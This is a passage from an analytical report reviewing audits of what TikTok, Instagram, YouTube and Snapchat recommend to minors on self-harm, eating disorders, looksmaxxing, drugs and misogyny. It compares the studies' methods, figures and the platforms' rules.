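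Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds* reports that TikTok objected to the test's design and said 95% of what the automated accounts received had nothing to do with self-harm. That figure leaves out the sad and depressive videos, which were the larger category, and the three manually operated accounts. Even by TikTok's figure, a child who watched 200 videos a day could see about ten related to self-harm. The Northeastern researchers warn against applying the results to English-speaking countries, where TikTok may spend more on moderation.

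### Accounts that try to avoid the subject

Amnesty's tests provide little evidence about what happens when a teenager looks up depression once and then tries to move on. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested this with 30 new US TikTok accounts, which received 8,727 videos in the first week of January 2026. They don't give the accounts' registered ages, so their results show how TikTok's feed responds to behaviour but can't show what it delivers to minors.

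On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress and half searched for help with depression or mental health. Every account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. A language model judged whether each video was about mental health. "Engaged" accounts watched those videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the others, "avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and "passive" accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds.

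Mental-health videos made up about 45% of what the engaged accounts received, 16–20% for the passive accounts and 11–13% for the avoidant ones. The wording of the first search made little difference to these totals, but it affected the mix of videos. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while the opposite was true of those that had expressed distress.

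It is harder to say how much was harmful, because Jamie and colleagues give two figures for the engaged accounts that can't both be right: 22.5% of all videos, including the search results watched on the first day, and 42.4% of the feed alone. Each account watched only 14 search results, about 5% of its videos, which is far too few to explain the gap. The lower figure is more plausible, because the higher one would leave almost no room for supportive videos among the 45% that concerned mental health. The corresponding figures are 16.0% for passive accounts and 10.3% for avoidant ones.

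"Harmful" also has a broad meaning here. The largest categories were self-diagnosis, such as misleading symptom checklists, and "toxic positivity", or cheerful advice that dismisses real distress. Videos about suicide and self-harm were slightly less common.

All these percentages depend on software that made many mistakes. When one person checked 100 videos, the software had caught every mental-health video, but only 63% of the videos it had flagged were about mental health. If it was wrong that often in the engaged accounts' feeds, the true share there was closer to 28% than 45%. It was even less accurate at identifying harmful videos. These errors matter less for comparisons between groups of accounts, because the same software labelled every group's videos.

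Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect, because even avoidant accounts were still receiving mental-health videos a week later. However, every account in the study had searched for the subject, so the study can't separate the effect of the search from what TikTok shows any new user.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Stated age | What the accounts had done | What counted | Exposure rate, share of posts |
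|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molly Rose Foundation, Instagram and TikTok | 15 | Viewed suicide, self-harm and depression posts over several months | Promotion, methods, suicidal thoughts, intense despair | 97% and 96% |
| Amnesty International, 2023, automated | 13 | Rewatched posts with listed terms, for ten hours | Potentially harmful mental-health posts | 17% in the first hour, 44% in the tenth |
| Amnesty International, 2025, by hand | 13 | Rewatched sad videos, for 15 to 20 minutes | Sad or depressive posts | Up to half |
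| Amnesty International, 2025, automated copies | 13 | Replayed part of one account's history | Sad, depressive or self-harm posts | 21.4% at most |
| Jamie and colleagues, engaged | Not given | Searched once, then lingered on mental-health videos | Harmful mental-health posts, including bad advice | 22.5% |
| Jamie and colleagues, passive and avoidant | Not given | Searched once, then showed no interest or skipped such videos | As above | 16.0% and 10.3% |

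Account behaviour and the definition both change from one audit to the next, so comparing the rows can't separate their effects, but comparisons within a single audit can. Jamie and colleagues applied the same labels to all their accounts during the same week, and the engaged accounts' rate was about twice that of the avoidant accounts. In the Molly Rose Foundation's sample of 300 Instagram videos, the rate is 8% if only promotion is counted and 97% if despair is counted as well. The definition therefore probably explains more of the spread than critics of test accounts tend to assume, although several months of training would change a feed more than the one week that Jamie and colleagues tested.

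A lower rate isn't necessarily safe. At the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, the 14-year-old after whom the foundation is named, the coroner found that harmful content on social media had played a "more than minimal" part. Amnesty International notes that roughly 13% of about 16,000 posts in the record of her last six months on Instagram related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That share is close to the bottom of the range in the table. One case can't establish a threshold, though, and the record may include posts she found for herself.

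### Which posts break the rules

No auditor checked every video against the platforms' rules and exceptions, so the Molly Rose Foundation's categories allow only a rough division between forbidden and permitted posts.

About 50 of the 642 videos promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, which makes them the clearest violations. TikTok bans such posts for everyone, and the foundation says they appear to breach Instagram's terms too. References to methods were more common, at about 60 videos on Instagram and 50 on TikTok, with some overlap. TikTok removes highly detailed descriptions of suicide or self-harm and keeps other descriptions away from minors, so it probably should not have shown most of its 50 to a 15-year-old. Amnesty's French accounts also received several videos in which people mentioned plans to end their lives that day, which TikTok's guidelines forbid.

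It is less clear whether videos that express suicidal thoughts without promoting suicide break the rules. According to the foundation, Instagram said when it launched teen accounts that it would no longer recommend suicide and self-harm content to them. Yet 44% of the Instagram videos referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Instagram seems to have broken its promise to teenagers by recommending these videos, even where they break no rule for adults.

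The remaining videos contained despair and nothing more explicit. Because the categories overlap, their share of the Instagram sample can only be narrowed to between 25% and 53%. These videos are borderline, and no single one would justify a complaint. One French mother told Amnesty International that she had reported harmful mental-health videos to TikTok for six months, and that the company found no violation in 90% of cases. Her experience suggests that moderators often see such videos and decide to leave them up. Many of the videos are also too popular to have escaped notice. On TikTok, 9% of the harmful videos in the foundation's sample had at least a million likes.

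TikTok nevertheless says it tries not to show borderline content in concentrated form, and its 2024 risk assessment for the EU lists sadness, grief, loneliness and hopelessness among the topics this covers. In a reply printed in Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025), the company said it uses machine learning to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may be "problematic if viewed repeatedly". The audits contradict this more directly than they contradict any of TikTok's bans. Amnesty found no sign that such videos were spread out in the feeds of its hand-operated French accounts, and a feed in which 96% of videos are about suicide, self-harm or despair is clearly concentrated. The audits don't show whether the safeguard failed or wasn't switched on for these accounts. The second possibility is worth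 considering because *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that TikTok held back an algorithm safety feature in an experiment.

When Meta cut back its automatic detection of many kinds of harmful content in 2025, it said publicly that it would keep looking for posts that break its suicide and self-harm rules, but declined to say the same about posts on intense depression, according to the Molly Rose Foundation. British regulation has a similar gap. The foundation says Ofcom requires platforms to keep depression-related posts out of children's feeds once the platforms have identified them, but doesn't plan to require platforms to look for such posts.

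### Support, recovery and promotion

Removing every sad post would also remove posts that help people. A review by Susi and colleagues, which the foundation cites, found that self-harm material online has both protective and harmful effects, though the harmful effects currently predominate. A Meta representative at the Russell inquest called the posts she had seen "nuanced and complicated", and said people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. That is a reasonable argument for letting someone publish such a post, but a much weaker one for recommending it to a 14-year-old who has just watched 20 others like it.

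Supportive posts exist in large numbers, but the recommender systems didn't always pick them. The foundation's researchers regularly found posts offering peer support or advice under TikTok hashtags, but only one of the 342 videos recommended in the For You feed was such a post. In France, Amnesty noticed no videos that appeared to come from mental-health professionals or support organizations. Jamie and colleagues found plenty of supportive videos in some feeds. Their engaged accounts had lingered on any video about mental health, including advice, while the foundation's accounts had a history of suicide and self-harm posts. A recommender system that closely follows users' interests would produce both results.

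The difference between support and promotion can depend on the viewer. A post about a month without self-harm may encourage one viewer to stop and remind another of the urge. A like can be ambiguous too. An 18-year-old told Amnesty International that she used to press "like" on videos about self-harm to give the person posting strength, and later realized that the person might take it as encouragement to continue. The recommender system also counts the like as a sign of interest, whatever she meant by it.

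Auditors deal with the ambiguity in different ways. In its automated test, Amnesty left a video out of its sad category when reviewers disagreed, which lowers the count. Jamie and colleagues counted dismissive cheerfulness as harmful, although its creators presumably meant it as support. In its survey of children, *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation asked separately about posts that make self-harm seem appealing and posts about feeling hopeless or suicidal. That distinction is useful because only the first kind clearly promotes self-harm.

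Platforms could avoid some of these judgements by limiting the number of posts about despair in a minor's feed, whatever the poster's intention. Moderators would still need to recognize the subject, but they wouldn't have to decide whether a teenager who wrote about feeling hopeless was asking for help or inviting others to join in. However, a limit based on subject alone would also restrict recovery stories, so a platform that wanted to keep those in the feed would still have to distinguish them from other posts.

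## What do feeds show minors about eating disorders and body image?

TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all ban posts that promote eating disorders, but auditors have found such posts in each platform's recommendations to teenagers' accounts. Much of what the platforms recommend to these accounts, however, is ordinary material about diet, fitness and appearance, which is lawful, popular and mostly allowed under the platforms' rules.

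### Early tests on TikTok

Diet content in teenagers' feeds became a public issue in 2021, largely through the Wall Street Journal. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), published that September, described internal company research on Instagram and teenage girls. The article opens with an 18-year-old who had joined Instagram at 13, later developed an eating disorder and blamed her time on the app. She remembered seeing sculpted bodies and exercise videos, neither of which Instagram forbids. In December the newspaper reported that it had set up a dozen automated TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, and that TikTok sent them tens of thousands of weight-loss videos within a few weeks.

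TikTok said that month that it was testing ways to spread out videos on subjects such as extreme dieting. In 2022 it banned the promotion of lesser-known signs of disordered eating, such as excessive exercise, according to The Verge Today.

The next prominent test was *Deadly by Design* (2022), published that December by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers used new accounts with a stated age of 13 in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The Independent's *TikTok ‘pushing harmful content into teenagers’ feeds’, study says* reported that there were two accounts in each country, one with a username that suggested a wish to lose weight. The researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. One account received a video referring to suicide within 2.6 minutes, and one received content related to disordered eating within eight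 minutes.

The accounts with weight-loss usernames received more harmful recommendations than the others, but this doesn't prove that TikTok's recommender system used the usernames. There were only four accounts of each kind, and accounts that behave identically can still receive very different feeds. The researchers also liked relevant videos as they appeared, so a small early difference between feeds could grow.

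Sources differ on what the test's best-known figure measures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate said in its press release, *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022), that its accounts received harmful content every 39 seconds. The Independent described the figure as the interval between videos *related to* mental health and body image, a category that could include advice and recovery stories. TikTok disputed the findings.

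The Center also listed 56 hashtags associated with eating disorder content, 35 of which had a high concentration of posts promoting the disorders, according to Newsio (2023). When the Center checked again about three months later, TikTok had removed seven of the hashtags and put a health warning on only three in the British version of the app. Newsio also reported that the remaining hashtags had gained 1.6 billion views, and that TikTok said it had removed the content that broke its rules. These checks mainly cover what users can look up, so they provide little evidence about what the feed shows. Removing all 56 hashtags would have been too broad if the other 21 carried mostly harmless posts.

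### Boys and "The Looks Trap"

Boys encounter a different kind of body-image content through looksmaxxing, an online movement whose followers try to become as physically attractive as possible. Much of it consists of skincare and gym advice, but some influencers promote extreme diets, unregulated drugs or deliberate injury. Tovey, a clinical social worker at the University of Michigan, writes in *Looksmaxxing isn’t just a TikTok trend* that many of these behaviours are also symptoms of eating disorders.

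The Center, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested how TikTok handles this material in *The Looks Trap*, a report published on 19 November 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром*). The researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the US, the UK and Ireland. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and recorded 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling (Faisal, 2026, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*).

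*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. In the second hour, seven in ten recommended posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, and the researchers classified one in four of all posts as violating TikTok's policies. By the end, five of the six accounts had received at least one post about suicide or self-harm. Faisal says the researchers judged that three had fallen into a rabbit hole of such content.

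The times sound alarming partly because the accounts scrolled so fast. Each went through about 1,130 posts in two hours, or one about every six seconds. Xue and colleagues give average use as roughly 90 videos a day. At that rate, 1,130 posts would take more than 12 days, and an ordinary user might take a week to reach the point the Center reports as the second hour. The Center's figure of a violating post every 29 seconds also depends on scrolling speed. If one in four posts were still violating, a boy who watched each video for 20 seconds would see a violating post about every 80 seconds. The one-in-four share is therefore more useful than the time between violating posts.

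Between the first hour and the second, harmful looksmaxxing posts tripled and posts about suicide and self-harm increased 19-fold. The Center presents this as escalation by TikTok's algorithm. But its campaign page says the 19-fold rise came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety", so the test can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of the accounts' changed behaviour. The 19-fold rise may also have started from only a handful of posts.

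The test suggests a link between subjects, because the accounts showed an interest in muscles and looks and TikTok added posts about suicide. A recommender system that relies on what similar users watch could make that connection without anyone at the company intending it. The connection would be less surprising if the researchers also lingered on despairing posts in the second hour.

TikTok replied that the behaviour did not reflect how real teenagers use the app and that six accounts could not represent them all. It also pointed to its safety settings for teenagers and keyword filters for parents. These are fair objections to using the one-in-four rate as an estimate of what most boys see, but they don't explain why posts that TikTok bans, or says it withholds from minors, reached any account with a stated age of 13. In the replies that Faisal and Antipov report, TikTok did not dispute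 how the researchers had classified particular posts.

Even if every label was right, violations made up a minority of the feed. If seven in ten posts concerned appearance and one in four broke a rule, at least 45% of posts concerned appearance and broke no rule that the researchers identified.

### What Meta found in its own data

Test accounts can't show whether real teenagers who are unhappy with their bodies receive more of this content, but Meta had the records to find out. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) disclosed an internal study in which Meta used its records to answer this question.

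During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often Instagram left them unhappy with their bodies. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what those teenagers had seen on the app over three months. They looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content, which included posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, explicitly judged body types, or related to disordered eating or negative body image. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a fuller version of the story, gives the results.

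| Exposure rate, share of what the teenagers saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder-adjacent content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Content Meta classed as mature themes, risky behaviour, harm and cruelty, or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

At the rates in the first row, a teenager who sees 200 posts a day would see 21 eating-disorder-adjacent posts if they were in the unhappy group and about seven if they were not. The other teenagers made up about four-fifths of the sample and, if everyone saw the same number of posts, received more than half of all the eating-disorder-adjacent posts.

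Meta's researchers stressed that the study can't show that these posts made anyone feel worse. Teenagers who see many such posts may come to dislike their bodies. Teenagers who already dislike their bodies may also search for the posts, follow accounts that publish them or pause when they appear, and the recommender system would respond to each of these signals. These two processes may reinforce each other. Something else, such as a friend's dieting or a sport that emphasizes weight, could also lead teenagers both to dislike their bodies and to view more of the posts. Separating these explanations would take an experiment in which Meta reduced the content for a random group of teenagers and compared their answers with everyone else's.

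The direction of causation matters less for judging whether Instagram protects vulnerable teenagers, because on any of these explanations, those who felt worst saw about three times as much of the material. It is less certain how much of it the recommender system chose, since teenagers also see posts from accounts they follow. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. That is plausible given how recommender systems work, but the percentages alone don't establish it.

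Meta's existing screening tools failed to detect 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. That figure covers all the sensitive content in the study, including posts about violence and suffering. Meta had built the tools to find violations of its rules, but most of this content violated none, and work on a tool to recognize it had only recently begun. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Meta catches posts that promote eating disorders, but it does show that a system designed to enforce rules misses almost all borderline content.

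According to Deccan Chronicle, teenagers, parents, paediatricians and Meta's own advisory council on eating disorders and body image had urged the company to limit how much of this content teenagers saw. A Meta spokesperson said the study showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram. The survey predates Instagram's teen accounts, so the rates may have changed. But according to Reuters, most of the posts the researchers counted were possibly harmful but permitted, with no age restriction, so a cut in age-restricted content would not necessarily reduce them.

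Instagram has also recommended more extreme material. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that when researchers signalled an interest in getting thin, Instagram suggested accounts full of images of underweight women. Many of these accounts explicitly promoted anorexia or bulimia, which Instagram's rules forbid. Instagram made these suggestions to teenagers' accounts as well as adults'.

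### YouTube's recommendations

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) comes closer than most audits to testing a platform against its own rules. Researchers created a profile of a 13-year-old girl in the US and simulated her first encounter with eating disorder content. They opened a video and recorded the top ten recommendations in the "Up Next" panel beside it. They did this 100 times, clearing the account's history and cookies each time, and collected 1,000 recommendations.

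The researchers sorted the videos into four groups, according to The Independent: harmful eating disorder content that appeared to breach YouTube's policies, other eating disorder content, weight-loss content, and everything else. About one in three videos were in the first group. According to CBS News, 638 videos concerned eating disorders or weight loss, so roughly 300 of those did not appear to breach the policies.

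Clearing the history makes these results easier to interpret than those from a long-trained account, because each set of ten recommendations followed from a single video. But CBS News says the researchers found their starting videos by searching for terms popular in eating disorder communities, and watching one of those is a stronger signal than watching an ordinary exercise video. The one-in-three rate therefore describes what YouTube offered a girl who had already reached such content, not what it offered 13-year-old girls in general.

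The Center repeated the test in 2026 with profiles in the US, the UK and the EU. The share of recommendations that were harmful had fallen from one in three to one in nine, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). In the UK test, the researchers watched ten potentially harmful videos about dieting and body image and classified the next 100 recommendations. Citi Newsroom reported that one in ten was harmful, down from one in four in 2024.

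The fall from 25 in 100 to 10 in 100 could be partly due to chance, because recommendations to one account aren't independent, but similar results in the US and the EU make a real improvement more likely. The Center's senior research manager said the results showed that regulation has an effect. But the US has no equivalent law and had a similar result, so other explanations are possible.

YouTube's support features seem to have improved less. In 2023, YouTube announced that panels offering help with eating disorders would appear below relevant videos in nine countries, including the US and the UK. In the 2026 test, the panels did not appear consistently where they were most needed. Google, which owns YouTube, said it had removed the videos identified in the report, according to Eastern Eye. The removals suggest that the videos broke a rule that applies to viewers of all ages, and that YouTube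 had not acted on them until a campaign group pointed them out.

### Why written rules fit this subject badly

A rule against promoting eating disorders is easy to apply to a post that praises starvation, but much harder to apply to a video of what someone eats in a day. A person eating small meals might be an athlete following medical advice, a teenager in recovery or someone who is becoming ill, and the video may not show which. TikTok's rules treat sports nutrition, restrictive diets and disordered eating differently, so a moderator has to judge the purpose of a diet as well as its content.

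Boys' content is also difficult because it falls under several rules, few of which mention appearance. The table applies the TikTok rules and British legal categories described earlier to some typical posts. Where their wording is ambiguous, the classification is an interpretation.

| Post recommended to a 13-year-old | TikTok's rules | Online Safety Act category |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of disordered eating | Banned for everyone | Primary priority content |
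| An influencer promoting unregulated muscle-building drugs | Banned as promotion of high-risk goods | Priority content, if it encourages taking harmful substances |
| Encouragement to injure oneself to look better | Banned if treated as promotion of self-harm | Primary priority if it counts as self-harm; priority if it counts as a dangerous challenge |
| A very restrictive diet presented as discipline | Withheld from minors; banned if it promotes disordered eating | Primary priority only if it promotes an eating disorder |
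| A gym routine, or a day of ordinary meals | Allowed | None |

Ofcom expects companies to keep both legal categories out of children's recommendations, so which one applies makes little difference to the feed. The last two rows are harder to tell apart. A diet presented as discipline for building muscle may restrict food as severely as one presented as a way to get thin, but it looks more like sports advice. A moderator or software trained mainly on content aimed at girls could easily miss it.

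Harmless posts can also lead to harmful ones. In Britain, the Centre for Young Lives used accounts posing as a 14-year-old boy, interviewed 11 experts and held discussions with 33 boys and young men, according to Kids and Youth. Its report, summarized in YouthLink Scotland's *Don't blame life, blame your face*, describes how content can escalate from skincare and gym routines to extreme ways of changing one's appearance. A 17-year-old recovering from an eating disorder told HealthTimes that a video of someone's daily meals or workout can start a spiral into counting calories.

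Banning the first video in such a sequence would be unreasonable, since most people who watch a workout don't become ill. Limiting how many similar videos a teenager receives would be more proportionate, although it would also affect a young swimmer who just likes training videos. A button that lets viewers decline these posts may be least useful to teenagers who are already ill. The same 17-year-old said it is hard to reject the posts during an eating disorder because "the eating disorder wants it".

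## What do feeds show minors about drugs, hate speech and misogyny?

Researchers have published less about drugs and hate in minors' feeds than about suicide and eating disorders, and most of their tests used only a few accounts. In these tests, Snapchat recommended drug videos to accounts with a stated age of 13 and suggested drug dealers to them as friends. TikTok and YouTube Shorts recommended large amounts of sexist and right-wing content to accounts with a stated age of 16. The platforms ban drug dealing, but their rules probably permit much of the sexist and political material.

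### Posts about drugs and alcohol

General audits often don't count drug posts separately. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube recommended in 2023 to accounts posing as 8- and 16-year-olds. Labellers recorded whether each video was unsuitable for children under 13 or distressing, but not whether it was about drugs or hate.

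Eltaher and colleagues came closer, with a "regulated goods" category that covers drugs but also alcohol, gambling and firearms. On 13-year-olds' accounts used only for scrolling, this category made up 0.33% of the videos recommended by TikTok and Instagram, and 0.67% of those recommended by YouTube. At those rates, a child who watched 200 videos a day would see about one regulated-goods video a day.

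The Heat Initiative, an American advocacy group, found far more on Snapchat. The group and a partner opened two accounts with a stated age of 13 (Istook 2026, *What Does a 13-Year-Old See on Snapchat in a Normal Week?*). Each account followed 50 creators that Snapchat had suggested and watched recommended videos for six hours. Together they received 256 videos about drugs or alcohol, roughly one every three minutes. Some showed how to grow marijuana or make drugs, and others showed very young children using substances. Istook doesn't give the total number of videos, so the share about drugs or alcohol is unknown. It would be about 6% if the accounts spent 10 seconds on each video and about 18% if they spent 30.

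Snap replied in *Our response to The Heat Initiative/ParentsTogether Action Report* (2026) that two accounts were too few to support broad claims, that the definition of unsafe content was too wide, and that the testers had apparently searched for sensitive topics. The last objection matters most because Istook describes the viewing as passive, but if the testers searched for drugs early on, the 256 videos partly reflect those searches. The objection to the definition is weaker because Snap also says most of the categories break its own guidelines.

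The best recent evidence on Instagram is a journalist's test of a single teen account, published in the Star Tribune. The feed recommended drug paraphernalia, including a ring with a tiny spoon associated with cocaine. Later, alcohol and nicotine products appeared in as many as one in five Reels. Those products are legal for adults, so most of these posts probably didn't break the rules that apply to all users, but Meta's current rules for teen accounts exclude alcohol and tobacco sales.

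Minors can see other users advertising drugs for sale, as well as posts that glamorize drug use. In December 2025 the Heat Initiative surveyed about 1,000 Snapchat users aged 10 to 17 in the United States. Istook reports that 17% had seen content about drugs or alcohol on the app in the past year, and that just over half of those had seen an advertisement for drugs or received an offer from another user. That is about 9% of all the children surveyed. The children saw drug and alcohol content most often in Stories, but almost as often in private messages, so a safer feed would remove only some of it.

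### How minors reach drug dealers

Early tests of access to dealers relied on searches. For the Tech Transparency Project's *Xanax, Ecstasy, and Opioids* (December 2021), researchers searched Instagram for drugs from accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17 and often found them for sale in two clicks. Instagram's algorithms then helped lead the accounts to sellers. When senators asked about the findings, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the platform did not allow accounts that sell drugs. Five months later, the researchers checked again for *Spot Check* (2022) and found very little had changed. These results are more than four years old and can't show how Instagram works today.

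A newer Danish test separates what accounts find by searching from what Snapchat recommends. For *Din digitale pusher i børnehøjde* (2025, roughly "Your digital dealer at a child's eye level"), the campaign group Digitalt Ansvar ran Snapchat accounts with a stated age of 13 between March and June 2025. The researchers first searched for dealers and exchanged messages with them. They then opened two new accounts that did no searching and only sent a friend request to one of the accounts that had dealers among its contacts. Within hours, Snapchat suggested at least 10 suspected dealers to one new account and more than 70 to the other.

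The same kind of software that selects posts for a feed suggested these accounts, and a child could add a seller with one tap. A 13-year-old who adds an older sibling whose contacts include a dealer could receive similar suggestions. According to Istook, Snap said in 2022 that its friend-finding feature would suggest minors only to users with whom they shared a certain number of friends. That rule offers little protection here, because a shared contact linked the new accounts to the dealers.

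Danish researchers had described the same pattern earlier. The Nordic Welfare Centre's *Dynamics of Social Media drug markets* reports that once a user adds one dealer, Snapchat suggests others who sell different drugs, and that sellers of vapes and snuff seem to spread the same way. That research doesn't focus on minors' accounts.

Snap told a Danish news site that it removes drug dealing when its own technology detects it or a user reports it. Digitalt Ansvar tested this by reporting 40 dealers' profiles. Snap removed 10 of the 20 reported through the app and none of the 20 reported through the web form that European law requires, saying the web reports contained too little information. When the group later reported dealers' messages instead of their profiles, Snap acted on most of the reports. The dealers were clearly breaking Snapchat's rules, so the exceptions that make posts about self-harm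 or dieting hard to judge don't explain why Snap left profiles up.

In a Dutch test, 15 people aged 13 to 18 searched Snapchat for vape dealers before and after Snap introduced new measures in August 2025. They found an average of 55 dealers each beforehand and 56 afterwards, according to TabakNee's *Doctors issue enforcement request against Snapchat for vape dealers*. This suggests that the measures didn't stop teenagers who were looking for vapes from finding dealers. The test covered only searches for nicotine products, so it doesn't show what Snapchat recommends to teenagers who aren't looking for them.

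### Misogyny on YouTube Shorts and TikTok

Researchers have studied misogyny more closely than drugs. In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) tested what YouTube Shorts and TikTok recommend to boys and young men. They focused on the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups and influencers.

The researchers set up ten accounts on ten blank phones, five for each platform. On each platform, two accounts had a stated age of 16 and two had a stated age of 18. In each pair, the researchers used one account to search for ordinary interests such as football, gaming and the gym, and the other to search for manosphere figures and ideas. The fifth account on each platform was a control with a stated age of 16, on which they signalled no interests.

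Each account except the controls went through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos. Between rounds, the researchers searched for a new topic and watched and liked the top five results. During the rounds, they watched and liked every manosphere, anti-feminist, racist or anti-LGBTQ video that appeared. They did this even on the accounts with ordinary interests, so those accounts simulated boys who search for football but like every sexist video they see.

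Baker and colleagues classified 61.5% of YouTube's recommendations and 34.7% of TikTok's as toxic. These averages combine minors' and adults' accounts and leave out the controls. The results for the four 16-year-olds' accounts average 55% on YouTube and 42% on TikTok.

| Account with a stated age of 16 | Time to first manosphere video | Toxic share of first 50 videos | Toxic share of all 400 | Toxic share of last 50 |
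|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts, ordinary interests | 17 min 27 s | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| YouTube Shorts, manosphere interests | 8 min 10 s | 0% | 72% | 88% |
| TikTok, ordinary interests | 8 min 49 s | 0% | 47% | 88% |
| TikTok, manosphere interests | 10 min 6 s | 2% | 37% | 58% |

The third column shows what the platforms recommended before the researchers searched for or liked anything. Only one of those 200 videos was toxic. The high rates came after the searches and likes, so they show how strongly the platforms respond to interest, not what they offer every 16-year-old boy. Each row covers only one account, so chance could explain the differences between rows, including the odd result that TikTok recommended more toxic content to the boy with ordinary interests.

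All eight accounts in the audit received some toxic content within 23 minutes, and the averages were about 12 minutes on TikTok and 8 on YouTube Shorts. Other organizations have sometimes misreported this. HOPE not hate, a British anti-extremism group, cites 23 minutes as the average time within which young men receive misogynist content. The audit's own summary also slightly overstates the toxic shares in the final round, giving 76% for TikTok and 78% for YouTube, while the accounts' results average 71.5% and 74.5%.

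Baker and colleagues adapted their method from a 2022 study by Reset Australia, a non-profit that ran ten fake male accounts on YouTube. The Reset Australia study reports that all ten received videos hostile to women or feminism, and that the recommendations became more overtly misogynist as the accounts followed and liked what YouTube suggested. Recommendations changed faster on Shorts than on ordinary YouTube. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the Irish result was due to chance on a few phones, although the accounts in both studies acted in ways that encouraged such recommendations.

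### Racism and other hatred

There is less evidence on racism, and none of these studies reports a separate exposure rate for antisemitism or violent extremism in minors' feeds. Eltaher and colleagues classified 5% of the videos that Instagram recommended to 13-year-olds' accounts as hate speech or hateful behaviour, compared with 1.7% on YouTube and 1.2% on TikTok. They rated all of it low in severity, a level that included mild stereotypes and a parody podcast mocking a controversial figure. But they also say the Instagram videos included racial abuse and misogyny, which is hard to reconcile with that rating.

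They also summarize a study by Williams and colleagues, who used five TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old girls. Of 600 videos, one in four promoted harmful ethnic stereotypes and one in five promoted damaging gender stereotypes. Those shares are far higher than the 1.2% that Eltaher and colleagues found on the same platform, probably in large part because stereotypes are a much broader category than hate speech.

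HOPE not hate's own, broader research draws on an analysis of more than 11,000 interactions on X, Instagram and TikTok. It describes how young men and women encounter harmful content through seemingly ordinary posts about subjects such as fitness and gaming. Because it covers young people in general, it doesn't establish what the platforms show minors.

Surveys suggest that many children see hateful posts. *Survey* (2026), a repost of a news story, reports that about one in six of the young Snapchat users in the Heat Initiative's survey had seen hate speech on the app. Ofcom found that 51% of children recalled seeing hateful content online. Neither figure measures how much of this content a recommender system chose.

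### How much of this the rules forbid

Baker and colleagues' definition of toxic content is much wider than any platform's hate speech rules. They divided toxic videos into four categories:

- Alpha masculinity covers videos that promote rigid ideas of manhood based on dominance, aggression, discipline, wealth or emotional restraint.
- Misogyny and anti-feminism covers videos that degrade or stereotype women, but also any that oppose feminism.
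- The reactionary right category covers racism and hostility to immigrants, LGBTQ people or progressive ideas.
- Conspiracy covers popular theories about vaccines, climate change and similar subjects.

Hate speech rules could apply to some videos in the misogyny and reactionary right categories, but to few in the other two. Misogyny and reactionary right videos made up about 24% of TikTok's recommendations to the 16-year-olds' accounts and 29% of YouTube's. A hate speech ban could have removed at most these shares, and probably much less, because both categories include ordinary political argument. On the TikTok account with ordinary interests, 78% of the last 50 videos were in the reactionary right category. Most reactionary right content across the audit was American political commentary, much of it hostile to transgender people.

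TikTok's September 2025 rules on demeaning stereotypes would bar it from showing a 16-year-old many of the sexist videos, or a 13-year-old many of the ethnic stereotypes that Williams and colleagues recorded. Both studies were published before those rules, so they can't prove that TikTok broke them.

Bans on individual influencers also did not fully keep them out of recommendations. Andrew Tate, the best-known manosphere influencer, had no active accounts on either platform during the Irish test, but he appeared in 582 recommendations on YouTube and about 90 on TikTok, mostly because other users had reposted clips of him.

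### The argument for narrow rules

A rule that excluded everything Baker and colleagues called toxic would restrict a lot of legitimate speech. One clip they describe shows a retired Navy SEAL telling viewers to work harder and discipline their minds. Many people also hold conservative views on gender or immigration, sometimes for religious reasons, and a 16-year-old has good reason to hear those views and the replies to them. Eltaher and colleagues note that American critics already worry that companies can censor covertly because they have wide freedom to remove posts, and that Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to uphold freedom of expression.

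Moderation mistakes are another reason to keep rules narrow. In Eltaher and colleagues' study, one labeller saw a comedy sketch as parody, while another couldn't distinguish it from serious hate speech. A moderator with a few seconds per video will make more mistakes like this, and under a broad ban, some of those mistakes will silence people who are mocking bigotry.

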